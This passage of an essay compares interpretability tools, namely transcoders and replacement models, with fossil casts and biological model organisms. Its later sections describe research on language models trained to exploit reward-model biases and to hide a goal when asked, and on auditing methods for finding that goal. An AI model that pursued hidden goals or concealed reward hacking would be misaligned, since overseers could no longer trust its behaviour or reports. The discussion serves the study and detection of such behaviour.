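The main reason to trust a transcoder more than a fossil cast is that the original network is still available. Falk and Holloway could only compare the marks on the Taung cast with the brains of other species. Researchers who doubt an arrow in an attribution graph can test it on the network itself. They can also measure the transcoder's reconstruction error on every input, but nobody can measure the gap between the Taung brain and its skull.

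Researchers can test a particular claim against the original network to find out whether it is wrong. This doesn't make untested graphs more reliable, because the sparsity pressure affects every graph. An untested graph is more like a specialist's opinion about a groove than a measurement of brain volume.

### Hacking's reasons applied to transcoders

For transcoders, the counterpart to the lettered grid is a network whose parts researchers already know. Korznikov and colleagues built a language model of this kind, and even an accurate transcoder only partly matched its true components. Such results may not carry over to other networks, just as the trend in chickens did not carry over to alligators. The fit between brain and skull improved with age in one species and worsened in the other. Nobody has shown how the match between features and true components changes from a small network to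 one like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Agreement between instruments is most convincing when they are unlikely to share the same faults. Two transcoders trained with the same sparsity penalty may produce the same artefact. Arora and colleagues provide a more independent check, because they traced the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin using neurons, without a transcoder. But they studied Llama, while the original claim was about Haiku. Skaer's microscopes, by contrast, showed the same dots in the same slice of the same platelet. Finding a similar pattern in two models with two methods is better evidence that language models in general can work this way than that the graph of Haiku is accurate.

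When researchers did use two methods on one network, the results sometimes differed, as the per-layer and cross-layer graphs did for the MIT License. Such disagreements can be useful. *Paleoclimate proxies and the benefits of disunity* (2024) argues that climate researchers benefit from keeping several records of the past, even conflicting ones, instead of trying to produce a definitive one. Comparing two conflicting graphs at least shows researchers which part of an explanation depends on the choice of transcoder, so they can test that part in the original network.

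Findings that pass such tests may also hold even if the theory behind the replacement model is wrong. If the superposition hypothesis were false, researchers would have to reconsider what a feature is, but Haiku would still have answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California ones.

Hacking's needle is separate from the microscope, so a fault in the microscope doesn't change what the needle injects. In most experiments on attribution graphs, however, the transcoder determines both what researchers think they are changing and the vector they add to or subtract from the network's state. If a "Texas" feature also contains information about something else, the intervention changes that too. The network's answer is still independent evidence, because the transcoder plays no part in producing it. Experiments that copy a whole internal state from one prompt to another,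 such as Ma and Rui's test of rhymes, are closer to the needle because they don't need a transcoder, but they are less precise.

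## Carrying findings from a model organism to its target

A *model organism* is a species that biologists study to learn about others, as when they study mice to learn about human disease. A mouse is not formed from a human the way a cast is formed from a skull cavity. Šekrst and Geld compare a replacement model to a model organism because in both cases researchers study a manageable substitute and draw conclusions about something else. Whether the comparison holds depends on what justifies such conclusions in biology.

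### Why biologists generalise from flies and squid

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University studied fruit flies in the early twentieth century, partly because the flies are small and breed quickly. Its experiments supported the theory that chromosomes carry hereditary traits. Morgan and his colleagues treated their findings as true of species as different as moths, cats and several plants.

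In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie explain what justifies biologists in applying findings from a model organism to other species. Often the reason is shared ancestry. If several related species have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it too, and the ancestor's other descendants have probably kept it. Basic mechanisms such as heredity tend to change least as species evolve, so findings about them apply most widely.

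The same reasoning works for animals that nobody can study directly. Researchers have no live specimens of the colossal squid, which weighs around half a ton and lives in the deep sea. In 2010, Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from measurements of smaller squid in the same family. The estimate suggested the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, so they proposed that it floats and waits for prey instead of chasing it.

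Biologists can also generalise from partial evidence about the target. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how nerve cells produce electrical signals, mostly from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the Atlantic squid. Researchers already knew that sodium and potassium had similar effects on the cells of frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore suggested that the detailed mechanism might be the same in those organisms.

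Even a close relative can be a misleading model if the trait in question has changed since the two species separated. Chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, but HIV does not affect them as it affects people, so using them to predict the course of the human disease would have given the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) lists them among the "negative models", animals that researchers study because they do not develop a human disease in the usual way.

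### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this problem in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out an odd consequence of the simplest policy, which is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The less researchers know about two species, the fewer differences they know of, so the policy would give them the most freedom to generalise when they know the least.

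Researchers need evidence that a proxy and its target work alike. But they use the proxy because they can't study the target fully. If they knew enough about the target to be sure of the resemblance, they might no longer need the proxy. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a minimal example. Suppose that in rats a substance X causes an outcome Y through an intermediate step Z:

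X → Z → Y

Researchers could check that people have the same mechanism as rats by establishing that, in people, X causes Z and Z causes Y. But this would already show that X causes Y in people, so the experiments on rats would have added nothing.

Steel's way out is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the whole mechanism in the proxy, then compare it with the target only at stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Some stages are especially useful because every effect of the cause has to pass through them. Khosrowi illustrates this with a longer chain:

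C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Let C be exposure to a substance and Y be cancer. Suppose the animal and humans are most likely to differ at Z and E, and that C can affect Y only through E. Researchers can then check whether changing C changes E in humans. If it does, the stages before E either match those in the animal or differ in ways that don't stop the effect. Researchers need to trace only part of the chain in humans because they still rely on the animal for the last step, from E to cancer.

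### A mould toxin in rats and mice

Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons from moulds. Aflatoxins caused cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. An experiment on people would have been unethical, so researchers had to decide whether humans were more like rats or mice.

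They compared how the liver processes the toxin. The liver first converts it into a form that can damage DNA, then makes it harmless.

| | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | Similar, but faster | Similar | Similar |
| Second phase | Extremely effective | Much less effective | Much less effective |
| Cancer after exposure | Not found | Found | Suspected |

In rats, the converted toxin attached to guanine, one of the four bases in DNA. The affected cells had unusually many mutations in which a guanine–cytosine pair became an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found the same kind of mutation in cultured cells from several sources, including humans. They concluded that the rat was the better model, and the inference from rats to people succeeded.

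Somebody who had tested aflatoxins only on mice and assumed that the result carried over would have declared a dangerous substance safe. Comparing the first phase across species would not have revealed the mistake, because that phase is much alike in all three and even faster in mice. The important difference is in the second phase. Age also matters, since some experiments on infant mice did find tumours.

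Even in the successful case, the comparison between rats and humans is incomplete. Human cells had more toxin attached to their DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the rat results understate the danger to people. But the human cells were in cultures and the rat cells were in living animals, and Trott notes that a fair comparison would also include rat cells in cultures.

Khosrowi mentions that another philosopher, Reiss, questions whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. Much of the evidence did come from people. In population studies, the link between aflatoxins and liver cancer remained after researchers accounted for hepatitis B.

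Khosrowi's own objection is that the method works better for explaining effects researchers have already seen than for predicting new ones. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some already had cancer. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets help only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Until someone hands out nets in the second region, statistics from there can't show how people would use them. Once someone does, the government can observe the effect directly and no longer needs the first region as a proxy.

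Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism, for example by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide on the nets. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* supports this general approach with case studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and argues that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

### Whether model organisms are models at all

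Philosophers disagree about what kind of stand-in a model organism is. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, think it represents other organisms. They distinguish its *representational scope*, the range of species it can stand for, from its *representational target*, the features or processes it is used to study. A rat might represent toxin metabolism in many mammals, or a particular disease in humans alone.

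Ankeny and Leonelli also think a model organism depends on a research community with shared databases, standard strains and centres that distribute them. On this view, axolotls and planarian flatworms don't qualify, although biologists use them widely.

Levy and Currie argue that biologists treat model organisms as specimens of a larger class. They contrast this with theoretical models, such as the one Vito Volterra built after the First World War. His son-in-law had noticed that predators made up a larger share of the fish in the Adriatic after fishing had almost stopped. Volterra described the numbers of prey, V, and predators, P, with two equations that come to this:

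change in V = rV − aVP

change in P = cVP − mP

Prey multiply at a rate r, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on a. Predators multiply at a rate that depends on c when they find prey, and die at a rate m. Over time the numbers rise and fall around average levels of r/a predators and m/c prey. Fishing that removes a share f of both changes these averages to

predators: (r − f)/a

prey: (m + f)/c

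Fishing therefore lowers the number of predators and raises the number of prey, and stopping fishing does the reverse, as in the Adriatic.

Volterra chose every part of this model. He could apply it to real fish because he knew which features they shared, above all that predators reduce prey and prey sustain predators. Morgan did not build his flies to resemble cats, but according to Levy and Currie, he could generalise from flies to cats without comparing every relevant feature because the two are related.

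Ankeny and Leonelli reply that an appeal to ancestry overlooks much of what scientists do to make an organism useful. *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* (Sartori 2023) also defends the view that organisms represent their targets. Sartori compares the inference from organism to target to reading a model with a key, which translates a property of the organism into a property of the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that researchers have to justify each translation case by case, because general background assumptions are not enough to show that it is correct.

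Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda take a middle position. They think the organism is only the physical carrier of a model, and the model consists of the parts researchers select and interpret.

The disagreement matters for replacement models because it affects how researchers can justify conclusions about the target. They can rely on whatever makes the proxy a typical member of the class if it is a specimen, but they have to show that it shares the relevant features with its target if it is a construct.

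### How far a replacement model is like a model organism

Šekrst and Geld make their comparison in a paper about a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of a language model. The first copy turns an internal state of the original model into a short English description, and the second tries to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original.

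They object that a description can identify a state without explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry', because the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to rebuild the state, in which case the second half could be false without making the score worse. They think a replacement model can likewise match the original's outputs without explaining how the original produces them.

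A cross-layer transcoder can match the original network's outputs without correctly explaining how the network produces them. The method's developers treat mechanistic faithfulness as a separate question from matching outputs, so the claim that researchers consider a transcoder faithful if its outputs match is too strong.

A replacement model also differs from a model organism in why it resembles its target. A rat's liver resembles a human liver because both descend from a common ancestor's liver, which is a reason to expect further similarities that nobody has checked. A transcoder's outputs resemble those of an MLP layer because researchers trained them to match, which gives much less reason to expect the same internal steps.

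A calculation with made-up numbers shows the difference. Suppose someone starts out undecided about whether a proxy and its target use the same mechanism. Without any training to match, the two might respond alike 90% of the time if they share the mechanism and 10% of the time if they don't. With training, they might respond alike 95% of the time if they share it and 90% of the time if they don't. After observing a match, the probability of a shared mechanism is

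Without training to match: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

With training to match: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The trained proxy matches its target more often, but the match is much weaker evidence about the mechanism.

A transcoder also shares no developmental history with the layer it replaces. The layer's neurons developed while the whole network learned to predict text, whereas the transcoder starts from random values after that training is over. Any similarity between them is closer to that between a bat's wing and an insect's wing, which evolved separately and do the same job with different parts. Some transcoder features closely match single neurons, but this is because the transcoder was trained to imitate the layer.

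The attention layers are an exception, because the replacement model keeps the original ones. In this respect it is more like a *humanised mouse*, a mouse with human cells or tissues in its body. Researchers can study the human cells in such an animal directly, though the mouse body around them may affect the result. Similarly, the attention layers receive part of their input from the transcoder, and they can't respond normally to a change when researchers freeze their patterns for a graph.

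By Levy and Currie's standard, a replacement model is closer to Volterra's equations than to Morgan's flies, because researchers construct it for a particular target and have to check the resemblance feature by feature. But Volterra chose the terms in his equations and knew what each one meant, while a transcoder learns its features in training and researchers have to work out afterwards what they do.

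### The circle when the target is available

The extrapolator's circle takes a different form for a replacement model. Biologists turned to rats because they could not test poisons on people, whereas researchers can change anything inside a language model and observe the effect. But they have no readable account of the model's steps to compare with the transcoder's account, and if they had one, they would not need the transcoder.

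Steel's method only partly solves the problem. At any given layer of a transformer, earlier layers can affect the output only through the residual streams, so these streams are bottlenecks of the kind Steel recommends comparing. But the cross-layer transcoder for the small Boolean network would have passed such a comparison at every layer, even though it skipped a step.

The method could not have caught this, because it lets researchers ignore differences that don't stop the effect. That works for finding out whether aflatoxins cause cancer in humans. But someone reading an attribution graph wants to know which steps the network took, so those differences may be what matters. To detect them, researchers have to intervene on the original network, as they did when they swapped Texas for California.

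### A language model with a planted goal

AI researchers use the term "model organism" in another sense, for a model they have trained to have a known trait so that they can study it. The trait is usually one that would be dangerous or hard to find in an ordinary model, such as a hidden goal. A model organism of this kind is a complete language model, unlike a transcoder, which copies another network's computation, and researchers can draw attribution graphs for it.

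In one example from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in *reward models* and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model scores a language model's replies during training, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. If the reward model has a bias, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the language model may learn to exploit it.

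Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a goal that it would not reveal when asked. They found features related to reward-model biases, and the mechanism was tied to the model's representation of its own role as the assistant. The goal therefore seemed to be part of how the model represented the character it was playing.

They then suppressed the bias features and counted how often two of the trained behaviours still appeared:

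| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyming postscript | about 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |

These large drops show that what the features write to the network matters for both behaviours, but a quarter of the postscripts and a seventh of the emergency advice remained. Some of that advice may have had nothing to do with the planted goal, because an ordinary model would also tell some users to call for help. The 6% should therefore be compared with how often ordinary Haiku gives this advice on the same prompts. The effect of suppressing unrelated features is also a relevant comparison.

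The case of chocolate in recipes was less clear. Most of the influence on the model's answer bypassed the bias features. Training may have linked recipe requests directly to chocolate, without much involvement from any representation of reward models. The transcoder could also have missed part of the path or replaced it with a shortcut. The graph alone can't show which of these happened.

### What a known training history can check

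Because researchers know how a model organism was trained, they can check whether a method finds the planted goal and compare methods on that basis. Ordinary models don't allow this check, because nobody has a list of their hidden goals. Šekrst and Geld recount that an automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of a model organism's behaviour without seeing its training data. Earlier auditors with sparse autoencoders had not managed this without the data.

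The training history shows that the researchers trained the model to favour chocolate, but not whether the finished model reaches "chocolate" through a general concept of reward-model bias or through a direct association with recipes. The same training could produce either, so the history doesn't provide a correct graph. A toy network with weights set by hand is a better check on individual steps, because its makers know both the steps and the behaviour.

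Success in finding a planted goal may not carry over to a goal that arises unintentionally. Training that aims at one trait may produce unusually strong and distinct features, while a goal that develops gradually could be spread over many weaker ones. Researchers also know which features to look for when they have planted the goal themselves, but with an ordinary model they don't know whether there is a goal to find.

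Biologists face a similar problem when they use animals to study human disorders. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that researchers often choose an animal because it shows the right symptoms, even if the causes are unknown or impossible to reproduce. Such an animal can help test treatments for the symptoms, but it is a poor guide to how the disorder begins. Likewise, a model trained to exploit reward-model biases shows what the behaviour looks like, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it in the same way.

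The choice of example can add another bias. Levy and Currie discuss the complaint that biologists favour species that are easy to keep and study but don't represent much of the living world. AI researchers have a similar reason to favour planted traits that appear often and are easy to recognise. A method could do well on a model trained to add rhyming postscripts, yet miss a goal that affects one reply in a million.

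In one respect, a model with a planted goal is more like a biological model organism than a transcoder is. It shares most of its training with ordinary Haiku, much as two related species share most of their evolutionary history. That is a reason to expect the two models to share much of what they learned before they diverged, such as how they represent places or grammar. But the hidden goal came from additional training that ordinary Haiku didn't have, so the shared training gives no reason to expect ordinary Haiku to have the same goal, or the same mechanism for pursuing one.

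A better test of whether the methods carry over would use faults that nobody planted but whose causes researchers can later find in the training records. Šekrst and Geld describe one such case, again from research on natural language autoencoders. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal states led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

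This case avoids the problem of looking for a trait the researchers had planted themselves. It was also easier than finding a hidden goal, because the fault was visible in the model's behaviour and came from identifiable data. Šekrst and Geld point out that for deliberate deception, the right answer is known only in models where researchers planted the deception.
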